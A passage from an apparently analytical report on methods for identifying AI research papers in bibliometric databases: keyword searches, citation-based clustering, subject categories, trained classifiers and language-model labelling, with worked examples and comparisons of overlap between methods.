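CSET's list misses three of the six, and the Liu query misses two, possibly three. The uncertain case is the DeepSeek-V4 report, because its abstract hyphenates "Mixture-of-Experts" (a design in which only part of the network handles each piece of text) and the query does not. Clarivate's *search rules* treat hyphens in names as spaces. If the same rule applied to topics, the query would find the report.

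These reports are preprints, so the test covers only the text available to a keyword search on arXiv. Clarivate's *Web of Science Core Collection Search Fields* lists author keywords and Keywords Plus among the fields that a topic search also covers. The Liu query also selects papers by subject category. These extra fields might let a search find a journal article whose abstract lacks the search terms, but not a report that exists only as a preprint.

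Adding "language model" would catch *DeepSeek-V4* but not the GPT-4 or Gemini 2.5 reports, which both lists miss, because the phrase isn't in either report's title or abstract. Adding "transformer" would catch the GPT-4 report, whose abstract has "Transformer-based model". In a broad corpus, it would also bring in papers on electrical equipment, much as "AI" brings in papers on artificial insemination. The Gemini 2.5 abstract contains neither term. It mostly describes what the models can do and what they cost to run, and says very little about how Google built them.

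The two reports that neither list matches are the only two from American developers. The abstracts of the Chinese reports contain more detail about training and design, and the matching terms come from that detail. Six hand-picked reports can't establish a pattern, but a keyword search would plausibly find fewer reports from a country whose developers publish less about their methods, even if the database held all of them.

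### Why use keywords, and how to maintain a list

Keyword searches are easy to start, and anyone can see why a paper was included. Liu and colleagues could trace much of WIPO's larger total to three terms because WIPO had published its search. Another analyst can remove those terms and count again in an afternoon. Liu and colleagues also offer their own query for others to use and refine, including in Scopus and patent databases.

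Keywords also work in languages that a trained classifier may not cover. CSET's classifier reads only English, so Schoeberl and colleagues recommend keywords for Chinese text, although they had not measured how well the Chinese terms perform. The Chinese list has four ways of writing "face recognition" but no term for "language model". Because the developers built the English and Chinese lists separately, some terms appear on only one. "Image processing" is only on the English list, so a paper on the subject might count if it has an English abstract but not if it has only a Chinese one. An analyst comparing countries should translate each list into the other language and check for missing terms.

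The main drawback of keywords is that the list has to be kept up to date. Schoeberl and colleagues tried two easier ways to update theirs, but the original hand-built terms did better in their tests. Even those terms found only half of the papers from leading AI conferences. An analyst should therefore test the list each year on the same kind of known papers used to check a database, plus a few frontier reports, and read any that the list misses.

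The missed papers will suggest new search terms, but some won't be usable alone. "Multimodal" appears in the abstracts of both the GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 reports, but doctors and transport planners use the word too. Requiring both "multimodal" and "benchmark" in the abstract would still find both reports and should exclude much of the irrelevant work. Searches for "transformer" could be limited to computer science journals and conferences, as WIPO did with some of its terms.

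Anyone who reuses the hit ratio should update the core query first, because a new term can fail if the papers that use it no longer contain the older vocabulary. If 1,000 papers contain a new term and only 250 match the core query, the ratio is 25 percent and the term fails without anyone reading the papers, even if all 1,000 are about AI. Reading a few abstracts for each term below 30 percent would catch this error. For terms that would add thousands of papers, a sample of 200 gives the share that are about AI to within about 7 percentage points, compared with nearly 20 for a sample of 25.

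If the keyword list changes, the analyst has to rerun the search for every year, as with a change of database. The analyst should publish the old and new lists with the results from each.

Adding model names to the keywords would bring in many irrelevant papers. "GPT-4" would find OpenAI's report, but also every study that used GPT-4 to mark essays or summarise medical notes, and "Gemini" would return papers from the Gemini telescopes. There are few enough frontier reports that an analyst can list them by hand and use the query to find everything else.

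## Selecting AI papers by citation links

A keyword search misses papers whose authors don't use the listed words. Those authors still cite earlier work, and an analyst can use the citations to find their papers.

### Three kinds of link

Take six papers, four of which cite others in the group.

| Paper | Subject | Which of the six it cites |
|---|---|---|
| A (2017) | A new network design | None |
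| B (2018) | A way to train on large amounts of text | None |
| C (2021) | A language model, described in English | A, B |
| D (2022) | A language model, described in Chinese | A, B |
| E (2023) | Faster chip code for training models | A, C |
| F (2024) | A hospital's use of a language model to summarise notes | C |

Direct citation links a paper to each paper it cites, which gives seven links here.

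Co-citation links two papers if later papers cite both, and the link's strength is the number of papers that do. For example, if only papers C and D cite both A and B, then A and B have a co-citation strength of 2. If only paper E cites both A and C, then A and C have a strength of 1.

Bibliographic coupling links two papers that have references in common, and its strength is the number they share. Papers C and D share two references, so their coupling strength is 2. Paper E shares one reference with each of C, D and F.

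Bibliographic coupling can link recent papers sooner than co-citation can. C and D are coupled from the day D comes out, but co-citation links form only after someone cites the papers, so D, E and F have none yet. Zitt and colleagues recount an objection from the 1980s that citations capture only "cold science", late and incompletely. They find the complaint about delay less convincing for bibliographic coupling, which can use a paper's whole reference list, including recent and little-cited works.

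### Growing a set from seeds

One way to use citation links is to start with a few papers that certainly belong, called seeds, and add papers that are closely enough linked to them. For example, a rule could add any paper that cites at least a given number of papers already in the set, and repeat until no more qualify.

| Seeds | Citations required | Papers added | Papers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
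| A, B | 2 | C, D, E | F |
| A, B | 1 | C, D, E, F | None |
| A, C | 2 | E | B, D, F |

With A and B as seeds and a threshold of two citations, C and D qualify first, and then E qualifies because it cites both A and C. Lowering the threshold to one adds the hospital study. Replacing B with C as a seed is worse, because it drops D, the Chinese paper, and keeps E, the chip code, even though D is as much about language models as C is. The analyst could recover D by also following C's references back to B. But with real papers, this step would also add the statistics textbooks and medical datasets that AI researchers cite.

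Requiring a fixed number of citations to AI papers also favours papers with long reference lists. If the threshold were ten, a review with 300 references, 10 of them to AI papers, would pass, while a laboratory's report with eight references, four to AI papers, would fail. Requiring instead that at least 30 percent of references go to AI papers would reverse both results.

A more refined rule uses a paper's citations to estimate the probability that it belongs to the field. *Constructing the Field of Philanthropic and Nonprofit Studies* (2026) suggests borrowing such an approach from Sinatra and colleagues, who used it for physics in 2015, partly because search terms such as "grant" had returned so many irrelevant results. Researchers still have to choose the seed papers and decide how high the probability must be to include a paper.

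### Clustering first, labelling later

In the other procedure, an algorithm divides the whole literature into research clusters without starting from seeds. The analyst then decides which clusters are AI.

How many clusters come out depends on a setting called the resolution. In one common version of the calculation, merging two groups of papers improves the result if

links between the groups / (papers in the first × papers in the second) > resolution

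If a group of 100 papers and a group of 200 papers have 300 links between them, out of 20,000 possible links, the density of links between the groups is 0.015. Merging them is worthwhile at a resolution of 0.01, which is below that density, but not at 0.02, which is above it. A higher resolution therefore produces more and smaller clusters.

In *An open approach for classifying research publications*, van Eck and Waltman of Leiden University's Centre for Science and Technology Studies (CWTS) sorted 71 million publications into research areas at three resolutions, with 4,521 areas at the finest level, 917 at the middle one and 20 at the coarsest. The coarsest areas average about 3.6 million publications, more than any of the general AI counts described earlier, so AI would probably share an area with other subjects. The finest areas average about 16,000 publications and have at least 1,000,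 so a new line of research with 600 papers can't have its own area at any level.

CWTS's *Classification of research publications based on data from OpenAlex* (2025) covers 87 million publications and again has 4,521, 917 and 20 clusters at its three levels. None of these cluster counts is the true number of fields in science.

The CWTS method also puts each paper in only one cluster per level. Zitt and colleagues call this kind of hard boundary a "violent approximation" of how research communities overlap. The method has to group the hospital study that uses random forests with either the AI papers or the medical ones, and the result may depend on the study's reference list.

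### The majority rule

CSET's Map of Science groups papers into clusters by their citation links, and it had more than 120,000 clusters when Schoeberl and colleagues used it to select AI papers. They identified AI papers in English with an older CSET classifier and those in Chinese with keywords. If a majority of a cluster's English and Chinese papers were identified as AI, they counted the whole cluster, including papers in other languages. The method therefore still relied on a classifier and a keyword list to define AI.

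This simple rule can misclassify many papers when about half of a cluster's papers are about AI. Suppose a cluster on crop monitoring and a cluster on medical imaging hold 1,000 papers each, and AI papers make up 45 percent of the first and 55 percent of the second. The rule excludes the whole crop cluster, including its 450 AI papers, and counts the whole imaging cluster, including 450 papers that aren't about AI. The resulting total of 1,000 matches the true number of AI papers, but precision and recall are both 55 percent. If most of the crop researchers work in one country, the count leaves out most of that country's AI papers.

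Moving the cut-off doesn't solve this. A 40 percent cut-off would include both clusters, with perfect recall but 50 percent precision, while a 60 percent cut-off would include neither. The count is also very sensitive to the labels in a cluster at 49 percent. If the cluster has 1,000 papers, a classifier update that changed 11 of them to AI would add all 1,000 to the count.

Mixed clusters are probably more common where researchers apply AI to another subject than where they build general models. The majority rule therefore probably distorts a count of language model research less than a count of AI research in farming or medicine. ETO calculates the share of each cluster's recent articles that concern AI, and separately the share that concern the development of large language models. An analyst can select papers individually in clusters where the relevant share is between, say, 40 and 60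 percent, and accept or reject the other clusters whole.

### How the Map of Science works now

ETO rebuilt the map in December 2025. According to its *Big changes to the Map of Science*, some of the old clusters included articles on very different subjects only because one cited another. The new version uses both citations and the similarity of titles and abstracts, which a multilingual language model measures. It has nearly 92,000 clusters, which don't correspond one-to-one to those that Schoeberl and colleagues tested.

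The clustering algorithm is partly random, so it can put the same paper in different clusters on different runs. ETO runs it five times and ignores a citation link if the two papers it connects landed in the same cluster fewer than three times. ETO then clusters the papers again, deletes any cluster with fewer than 50 papers, and moves each of those papers to the remaining cluster it is most strongly connected to.

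ETO also screens out articles that are likely to make the clusters unstable. To help shape the clusters, an article must meet one of two conditions:

- it is more than four years old and cites at least ten others; or
- it is more than 1,000 days old, cites at least one other and has at least one citation itself.

ETO adds the remaining articles afterwards. Between full rebuilds, it assigns each new article to the cluster that the article cites most and creates no new clusters.

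ETO last defined the clusters in 2025, and because of the age limits, no paper published after early 2023 helped to shape them. A 2026 paper on training AI agents therefore goes into a cluster that older work defined. This may not matter if the question is only whether the paper is about AI, since the older papers most closely related to it probably are too. But it makes the clusters a poor way to spot a new frontier topic.

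### OpenAlex topics

OpenAlex's 4,516 topics are built on the CWTS clusters. Van Eck and Waltman named the original clusters by giving the language model GPT-3.5 the titles of the 250 most cited publications in each one, which cost slightly less than 50 dollars in total. They thought the names were a substantial improvement on the lists of terms from their older method, but they did not test the names systematically.

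*Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) reports that such labels can closely resemble those that human experts write. But even a good name reveals little about how mixed a cluster is, and 250 titles are under 2 percent of an average CWTS area. An analyst who selects every topic with an AI-sounding name should read some of the less cited papers in each topic before trusting the count.

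OpenAlex no longer uses citations to assign papers to topics. Until October 2026, its classifier was trained to predict each paper's citation cluster from the paper's title, abstract, journal and citations. The replacement reads only the title, the abstract and the name of the journal or repository, according to OpenAlex's *Topics*. On a random sample of works, the new classifier's main topic matched the choice of two AI judges 81.7 percent of the time, compared with 24.8 percent for the old one. OpenAlex acknowledges that this test favours the new classifier, because the judges also worked from the text. On arXiv papers, agreement with the broad field of the category that authors had chosen rose from 75 to 83 percent.

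The topic names stayed the same, so two counts of the same AI topic, one from September 2026 and one from November, could differ greatly without any change in research. OpenAlex has kept a copy of the old assignments from October 5, 2026, which analysts can use to check for this.

### Combining words and citations

Bibliometricians worked on many of these problems for nanotechnology, another field that spreads across older disciplines. There is good reason to use both citations and words, since Zitt and colleagues note that citations have done well on precision in retrieval tests, while words tend to do better on recall.

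Zitt and Bassecoulard (2006), in *Delineating complex scientific fields by an hybrid lexical-citation method*, combined keyword searches with citation links to select nanoscience papers. *Delineation of scientific fields* describes the approach in three steps. A keyword search finds a seed set of papers, citation links expand it, and a statistical analysis divides the result into groups so that experts can decide where the field should end. For AI, the experts might keep a group on robot learning and reject one on logistic regression in public health. They could inspect the papers in each group before deciding, instead of guessing in advance what a search term will bring in.

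Mogoutov and Kahane (2007), in *Data search strategy for science and technology emergence*, used citations to improve the keywords instead. They began with papers containing "nano", identified subfields from the citations between journals, and extracted further search terms from each subfield. The final selection is still a keyword search, so others can read and rerun it. Their method could help with the ageing AI keyword lists described earlier, because terms that are common in a new subfield may be too rare in the whole field to be noticed.

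Analysts disagree about when to combine text and citation data. Zitt, Lelu and Bassecoulard (2011) compared word-based and citation-based clusters in *Hybrid citation‐word representations in science mapping* and found considerable agreement, but not enough for one to replace the other. They preferred to keep the two separate at first because the differences are informative. ETO combines them before clustering. This means text can help place a paper with few references, but it is harder to tell why a paper ended up in a particular cluster.

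Clusters can also be useful after a keyword search has selected the papers. Sjögårde's query found 78,519 papers on AI in medicine, 353 of them from Karolinska Institutet. He gave the leader of the university's AI project a map of their citation clusters. It showed that the university's researchers used AI extensively on text and numbers as well as images, although several managers had described a common belief that medical AI was mostly about images. The project leader still had to explore some clusters in detail to learn what they contained.

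### Citation links at the frontier

A new paper has few citations, so an analyst has to assign it to a cluster by its references. ETO warns that articles can change clusters as they gain citations.

Reports from AI laboratories can be harder to classify because some cite very little. If a report has three references and two are to mathematics tests, a rule that assigns each report to the cluster it cites most could classify a report on a general model as mathematics. A report with no citation links may be excluded before anyone checks whether it is about AI. Schoeberl and colleagues limited their comparison to publications that cited, or were cited by, at least one other publication.

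Missing data can have the same effect as missing references. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared OpenAlex's 2018–2024 journal articles before and after a major rewrite of the database and found more references in the newer release. The same citation rule could therefore select different papers from each release.

A system card that exists only on a company's website is a worse problem, because it has no database record for citations to link to, even if hundreds of researchers cite it. Those citations may still appear in the text of reference lists, so searching the lists for frequently cited items without a database record would be a sensible way to find some of the missing reports.

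Citation links are most useful when wording makes relevant papers hard to find. In the six-paper example, C and D have the strongest coupling even though they are in different languages and don't cite each other. The same would hold for two English papers that used different names for one technique. The abstracts of OpenAI's GPT-4 report and Google's Gemini 2.5 report contain no standard AI terms, but an analyst can still find a report like these if it cites enough AI papers.

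Some evidence suggests that selecting papers by citation links works. The Map of Science method found 76 percent of the papers from leading AI conferences, compared with 50 percent for CSET's keywords. Citation links may not explain the whole difference, because a classifier had labelled the English papers in the clusters and might have done well on those papers anyway. The case for citation links is stronger for papers in languages other than English and Chinese. CSET's classifier and keyword lists didn't cover those languages, so a paper with no English or Chinese text could enter the count only through its citation links.

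## Selecting AI papers by subject categories and trained classifiers

Many papers already have a subject label. A database may have assigned it to the paper's whole journal, the authors may have chosen it, or a model may have predicted it from the text. Classification-based methods count every paper labeled as AI, so the analyst's main decision is which source of labels to trust.

### Journal categories

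Web of Science assigns subject categories to journals, and each article takes the categories of its journal. One of them is "Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence". Selecting papers by this category takes a one-line query, which anyone with access to the database can repeat.

The category misses about two thirds of AI articles. Lu (2024), in *An ensemble approach for research article classification*, compared it with human labels for 4,000 articles. Of the labelled articles in the category, 93 percent were about AI, but the category contained only 32.5 percent of all the AI articles. The articles wrongly included were on subjects such as human-machine interfaces and chemometrics, the statistical analysis of chemical data. The category misses AI articles because categories are assigned to journals instead of individual papers. If the hospital study that uses random forests appears in a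 medical journal, it gets a medical category.

Journal categories are more useful for identifying papers in a discipline than for identifying the AI papers among them. To count AI papers in the natural sciences for the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI combined the Web of Science categories for each science with seven search terms, including "machine learning" and "large language model". For example, it used the category to find chemistry papers and the search terms to find the AI papers among them.

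### arXiv categories

Authors and moderators assign arXiv categories to each paper individually, so the categories don't depend on where the paper later appears or how its abstract is worded. This helps identify reports that keyword searches miss, such as those on GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5.

arXiv defines its "Artificial Intelligence" category to exclude computer vision, robotics, machine learning, multiagent systems, and computation and language, because each has its own category. An analyst who counted only the "Artificial Intelligence" category would miss any language model paper filed solely under computation and language. Schoeberl and colleagues therefore counted papers in all six categories. They left out neighbouring categories such as neural and evolutionary computing, partly because papers there often had one of the six labels too.

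### Field scores computed from text

For papers that nobody has categorised, a program can compare the text with a description of each field. Aiken and colleagues described each field by its Wikipedia page and the academic works cited there. A language model turned each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts on similar subjects. The researchers did the same for the title and abstract of every paper, then scored each pair of paper and field by cosine similarity:

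score = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching items, and |a| is the length of a as a vector. If each list had only two numbers, and the field of AI were (3, 4), biology (4, −3) and a paper (4, 3), the paper would score 24/25 = 0.96 for AI and 7/25 = 0.28 for biology.

Schoeberl and colleagues used scores of this kind in one of their four methods. They counted a paper if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among its three highest-scoring subfields. The weakness of this rule is that whether a paper counts depends on its scores in other fields. A paper on describing pictures aloud might score 0.90 for AI but be excluded because it scored slightly higher for computer vision, natural language processing and speech recognition. Another paper might not closely resemble any field but still be counted because AI was in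 its top three. When Schoeberl and colleagues checked the rule against arXiv's labels, it had 80 percent precision and 64 percent recall.

The OECD selects AI papers using field tags from OpenAlex. According to its *OpenAlex Methodological note*, papers tagged with computer vision, speech recognition or natural language processing count only if they are also tagged with artificial intelligence or machine learning. The OECD concedes that its results are likely to be conservative. They could miss research on general models, since a paper on language models could have the natural language processing tag but neither of the two required tags.

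Field scores make it easy to find applications of AI. An analyst can search for papers that score highly for both AI and biology, which a single AI label doesn't allow.

### The CSO Classifier and its restriction to computer science

Since 2025 the AI Index has drawn on OpenAlex and used the CSO Classifier, which assigns papers to topics in the Computer Science Ontology. The ontology is a hierarchy of about 15,000 topics, of which 2,369 concern AI. The classifier reads the title and abstract in three stages:

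1. It looks for direct mentions of a topic, such as "convolutional neural network".
2. It uses word embeddings to find topics related to the paper's vocabulary, even if the paper doesn't name them.
3. It merges the two sets of topics, removes those that fit poorly with the rest, and adds the broader topics above each one in the hierarchy.

Like a keyword list, the hierarchy needs maintenance, but specialists do it. In *Computer Science Ontology v3.4.1*, the Open University research group SKM3 announced about 100 new AI topics, including large language models and prompt engineering. The group chose them with researchers at Stanford.

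The AI Index runs the classifier only on papers that OpenAlex labels as computer science. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports about 258,000 English-language AI papers for 2024, or 40.9 percent of all computer science papers in OpenAlex. Limiting the classifier to computer science probably prevents many errors, since terms from a computer science hierarchy can mean something else in medicine or education.

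It also excludes anyone whose AI research has a different label. The hospital study would be excluded if OpenAlex filed it under medicine, as would work like AlphaFold if it were filed under biology. This could leave out a lot of research. *AI for AI* (Sachini, Sioumalas-Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) found that many publications in mathematics and decision science could count as AI-related, as could some in medicine, psychology and the humanities.

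The restriction may also explain why the index's figures for 2024 include about 118,000 papers on computer vision but only 5,000 on robotics, since many robotics papers plausibly have an engineering label.

Stanford HAI's separate count for the natural sciences recovers some of this work. It covers ten groups of disciplines, from astronomy to medicine, but not engineering, mathematics, economics or education. An AI paper in one of those four subjects is counted only if OpenAlex labels it computer science. Adding the two counts wouldn't give a sensible total, because they come from different databases and can include the same paper twice.

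Restricting the count to computer science probably does little harm for research on general models, because most of that work is computer science by any standard. It matters more when comparing countries or universities, because it favours those with large computer science departments over those that do their AI research in hospitals and engineering schools. OpenAlex replaced its topic classifier in October 2026, so the next AI Index could also gain or lose papers because OpenAlex has relabelled them.

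### CSET's trained classifier

A trained classifier learns from examples which papers count as AI. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) first described CSET's approach, which takes its examples from arXiv. Schoeberl and colleagues built the later version.

1. They treated every arXiv paper in at least one of the six AI categories as a positive example, and every other arXiv paper as a negative one.
2. They held back 234,353 papers for testing, 37,136 of them AI papers.
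3. They took SPECTER, a language model already trained on scientific papers and the citations between them, and fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning means adjusting the model's internal values until its predictions match the labels on the training examples.
4. They ran the model on the held-back papers and compared its predictions with arXiv's labels.
5. They applied it to the English-language papers in CSET's merged corpus.

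This test produced the 89 percent precision and 87 percent recall mentioned earlier. The model found about 32,300 of the 37,136 AI papers, missed about 4,800 and wrongly included about 4,000 others. The 2019 version, based on SciBERT, another scientific language model, had 83 percent precision and 85 percent recall. The number of arXiv papers with AI labels grew by 130 percent between the two versions, so the improvement may come as much from the extra examples as from the new model.

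Precision would probably be different outside arXiv, so the 89 percent measured there isn't a safe assumption for a broad corpus. About 16 percent of the test papers were AI papers, and the model wrongly included 2 percent of the rest. In a corpus of a million papers of which only 4 percent are about AI, the same error rates would give 34,800 correct papers and about 19,400 wrong ones, or 64 percent precision. The real figure is likely to be higher, because most of arXiv is mathematics, physics and computer science, which are harder to tell apart from AI than history or nursing.

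CSET can retrain the model as new labels arrive, which is an advantage over keyword lists, where someone has to think of new terms. But the definition of AI then changes with how arXiv's authors tag their papers. If more of them start to tag ordinary software papers as AI, the next version of the model will count similar papers as AI wherever they appear. Measuring a trend therefore requires using the same version for every year, as with a keyword list.

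The approach also depends on how well arXiv's categories match the field. When Aiken and colleagues used it to find cybersecurity research, precision was only 80 percent and recall 75 percent.

### Testing a model against its own labels

Testing a classifier on papers held out of its training keeps it from scoring well by memorising them. This doesn't help if the labels are wrong, because the same authors and moderators labelled both sets of papers. Suppose astronomers use neural networks to sort galaxies and file their papers only under astrophysics. The classifier learns that such papers aren't AI, and it is scored as correct each time it leaves one out.

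Lu makes this objection to the 2019 version and concludes that its true recall must be significantly lower than reported. The size of the problem depends on how AI research is defined. Lu's labels count applications of AI, which makes omitting the galaxy papers an error, but an analyst who wants only research that develops AI would want to exclude them.

A test on arXiv's labels also favours methods trained on those labels. Siebert and colleagues reported 85 percent accuracy for an earlier classifier. Dunham and colleagues estimated that it had 74 percent precision and 49 percent recall on arXiv papers. The lower figures may partly reflect a worse classifier and partly a different definition of AI.

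Papers from leading AI conferences provide a partial test of CSET's classifier, because conference reviewers chose them without reference to arXiv's categories. The classifier identified 81 percent of them as AI, the best result of the four methods that Schoeberl and colleagues compared. However, many of these papers were also in its training data, and a set of only AI papers can't show how often the classifier mislabels other papers as AI. A better test would combine hand-checked papers from other fields with conference papers that never appeared on arXiv, which make up perhaps a fifth of recent papers at the main machine learning conferences.

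The papers that the classifier rejected are informative too. Schoeberl and colleagues list five:

| Subject of the rejected paper | Conference |
|---|---|
| Releasing data for mining while protecting privacy | KDD, 2011 |
| Trade on the Silk Road marketplace | WWW, 2013 |
| Correcting selection bias in causal and statistical inference | AAAI, 2014 |
| Guarantees for a greedy optimisation method | ICML, 2017 |
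| Optimisation spread across a network of computers | NeurIPS, 2018 |

The classifier was surely right to reject the Silk Road paper, so 81 percent understates its recall. Rejecting the optimisation papers is harder to justify. Developers train large models by optimisation across many processors, so a theoretical result about doing this efficiently could matter to them, though such papers often read like mathematics. arXiv also has a machine learning category under statistics, which wasn't one of the six, so any paper filed only there was a negative example in training.

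Five papers are too few to show how common each kind of rejection is. Reading a random 200 of the roughly 16,800 conference papers that the classifier rejected would give a reasonable estimate.

### Combining categories, keywords and a language model

Lu's team combined the methods to try to avoid the weaknesses of each. They began with a deliberately broad search of Web of Science articles from 2013 to 2022. The search added 196 keywords and ten of the database's citation topics to the query by Liu and colleagues, and returned about 2.5 million candidate articles.

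The team sampled 4,000 articles from these for labelling. Two computer science students read each title and abstract and decided whether the article was about AI, using a written definition based on statistical learning. They discussed their disagreements with the team, and an AI expert settled those that remained.

The classifier, EnsembleAI, combines three methods. SciBERT uses the title and abstract to estimate the probability that an article is about AI. A small decision tree makes a second estimate from the article's Web of Science categories. A keyword search gives a yes or no, using only terms for which all 20 sampled articles were about AI. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups, then turns the three results into one decision.

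The team tested the classifier by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the 4,000 articles into five parts, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science AI category | 93.4% | 32.5% | 48.2% |
| Liu query | 98.0% | 66.9% | 79.5% |
| SciBERT alone | 92.8% | 89.6% | 91.1% |
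| Any of the three parts says yes | 90.2% | 97.8% | 93.9% |
| EnsembleAI | 91.5% | 97.3% | 94.3% |

SciBERT accounts for most of the gain over the Liu query, and adding the categories and keywords accounts for most of the rest. The support vector machine contributes very little. A rule that accepts any article accepted by at least one of the three parts performs almost as well and is easier to explain.

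The 97 percent is the share of AI articles captured among the candidates, not across Web of Science as Lu's abstract says, and the loose search missed some AI articles. The team ran the classifier on 2,500 random articles from the whole database. It labelled 110 as AI, and 105 of those were among the candidates. Multiplying 97.3 percent by 105/110 gives overall recall of about 93 percent, though this assumes the classifier labelled the random articles correctly.

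The team also concludes that its method performs best among the machine learning approaches to this task, but the scores don't support that comparison because CSET tested its classifier on different papers with different labels. To tell which is better, both would have to be tested on the same articles, labelled under one definition.

One of Lu's findings challenges the idea that definitions matter much. When the team labelled a small set of articles under different definitions of AI, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.9, where 1 is perfect. But the definitions Lu quotes are general descriptions of machines that do intelligent things, and none of them separates developing AI from applying it. Whether a hospital study or a galaxy survey counts as AI research depends on that distinction, so the high agreement is weak evidence that definitions don't matter for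 such papers.

Researchers would need to change EnsembleAI before using it to study the frontier. It relies on Web of Science categories, which arXiv preprints don't have. Its keyword list includes "genetic algorithm" and "ant colony optimization" but not "language model". *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (Lu, Tang and Zhou, 2023) reports that its version of EnsembleAI finds a more interdisciplinary field than earlier methods did, which makes it better suited to tracking the spread of AI.

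### Labelling papers with a large language model

All of these classifiers need existing labels, and no database labels papers as frontier research. A large language model can instead follow a written definition. An analyst could tell it to accept papers that develop general models and reject those that only use them, then change the instruction without relabelling thousands of examples.

Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024), in *AI on AI*, tested OpenAI's GPT models as substitutes for expert annotators of AI papers. Because they used arXiv's labels as the correct answers, a milder form of the circularity problem remains. The models hadn't learned from CSET's training set, but they were still scored on how well they reproduced the judgement of arXiv's authors.

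To count papers on language model development, Aiken and colleagues prompted Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarize each paper's title and abstract in one sentence, then to classify the paper from that summary. Precision was 88 percent and recall 100 percent, compared with 86 percent precision and 73 percent recall for chip design and fabrication. This method required far fewer hand-labelled papers than training a classifier would have. The perfect recall warrants some caution because papers on developing language models are rare, and a random test sample may contain only a few. The model also can't classify a paper by a detail that the summary left out.

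More recent projects have used newer models on a larger scale, though for slightly different tasks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, used DeepSeek V4-Flash to decide which papers to include and to extract information from them. The corpus had 112,303 papers, too many for the project to pay people to read. Two people labelled 231 papers to check the model's answers, and the researchers repeated the task on 150 papers with models from several companies. The 231 labelled papers give a useful but rough estimate of the model's accuracy. If the model agreed with people on 90 percent of them, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, or about 4,500 papers in the full corpus.

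Cost still limits the choice of model. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) labelled about 56,800 conference papers by features such as research type and whether the authors shared code or data. The researchers ruled out any Google or OpenAI model that would have cost more than 300 dollars for the full set, or about half a cent per paper. They also ruled out models with downloadable weights, which would have taken too long to run on their own hardware. At that rate, labelling Lu's 2.5 million candidates would cost about 13,000 dollars, and CSET's 72 million publications about 380,000. Reading only titles and abstracts should be much cheaper, since identifying features like shared code usually requires reading more of the paper.

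Repeatability is a more serious problem. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the same researchers measured accuracy over five runs. If two runs disagree on 2 percent of a million papers, that is 20,000 papers, and most of them will probably be borderline cases, such as applications, rather than a random selection. A company can also withdraw a model, after which nobody can rerun the count. A model with downloadable weights avoids this, which is a good reason to accept slower processing. With either kind of model, the analyst should publish the prompt, the exact model version and the label for every paper.

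Checking one method against another helps only if they make different mistakes. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) combined keywords with language models to find papers that use such models. The researchers inspected papers by hand at several stages, but not those on which all three of their label sources agreed. They acknowledge that a paper missed by all three would stay missing. All three could easily miss a study whose abstract never mentions the language model it used. To find such cases, researchers would have to read a random sample of the papers that every method rejected.

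Using these methods in sequence is probably the most practical way to count research on general models. A trained classifier with a low cut-off can remove the millions of papers that are clearly about something else. A language model can then apply the narrower definition to the remaining papers, and people can check a sample of both the accepted and the rejected papers. Unlike arXiv's labels, their judgments would reflect the analyst's own definition of frontier research.

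## Comparing the results of several definitions

Schoeberl and colleagues ran four methods on the same 72.6 million publications from CSET's merged corpus, so the choice of database can't explain the differences in the results. The methods were searching for keywords in English and Chinese, scoring each paper against descriptions of fields, applying the classifier trained on arXiv labels, and selecting whole research clusters.

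| Method | AI papers | Chinese affiliation | US affiliation | EU affiliation | Title or abstract in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2,489,773 | 44% | 13% | 14% | 26% |
| Field scores | 2,719,355 | 41% | 13% | 14% | 21% |
| Trained classifier | 2,711,210 | 38% | 14% | 16% | 19% |
| Research clusters | 1,733,379 | 35% | 13% | 15% | 16% |

The country figures are percentages of the papers that list an affiliation for at least one author. These papers make up 78 to 83 percent of each set. A paper with authors in two countries counts for both.

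China's share varies by nine percentage points across the methods, while the US share barely changes. The methods that selected more Chinese text also gave China a larger share, so much of the variation probably comes from how well each method handles Chinese. For instance, the keyword search includes a list of Chinese terms, while the classifier works only on English text.

All four methods rank China first, the EU second and the United States third. China's share is 2.7 to 3.4 times the US share, depending on the method. But the United States ranks first in leading conference papers. The comparison between these two countries therefore depends more on how the analyst defines "frontier" than on which of the four methods selects the AI papers.

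### Calculating the overlap

The methods selected about 5 million papers between them, but all four agreed on only about 595,000. The overlap share is the number of papers that every method selected, divided by the number that at least one selected:

overlap share = 595,000 / 5,000,000 ≈ 12 percent

About 2 million more papers appeared in two or three of the sets. The remaining 2.4 million, nearly half of the total, were each identified by only one method.

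For two sets A and B, the overlap share is also known as the Jaccard similarity:

overlap share = |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|)

The subtraction avoids counting the shared papers twice. The calculation is useful because two methods can produce similar totals from different papers. The totals for field scores and the classifier differ by only 0.3 percent, but 56 percent of each set, or about 1.52 million papers, is also in the other. Together the two sets contain about 3.91 million distinct papers, so the overlap share is 39 percent. Each method selected roughly 1.2 million papers that the other did not.

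Two methods can produce the same total from different sets of papers if each includes about as many papers that the other leaves out. The papers found by only one method may come from different countries or cover different subjects than those found only by the other.

Published overlap figures are easy to misread because they are percentages of different totals. The classifier selected 70 percent of the papers in the research clusters, but the clusters contain only 45 percent of the papers the classifier selected. Both figures describe the same 1.2 million papers, for which the overlap share is 38 percent.

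The sizes of the sets also limit the overlap share. If one method selects 1.73 million papers and another 2.72 million, the share can't exceed 64 percent, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. Adding another method can't raise the share, so an overlap of 12 percent among four methods is not directly comparable with 19 percent among three.

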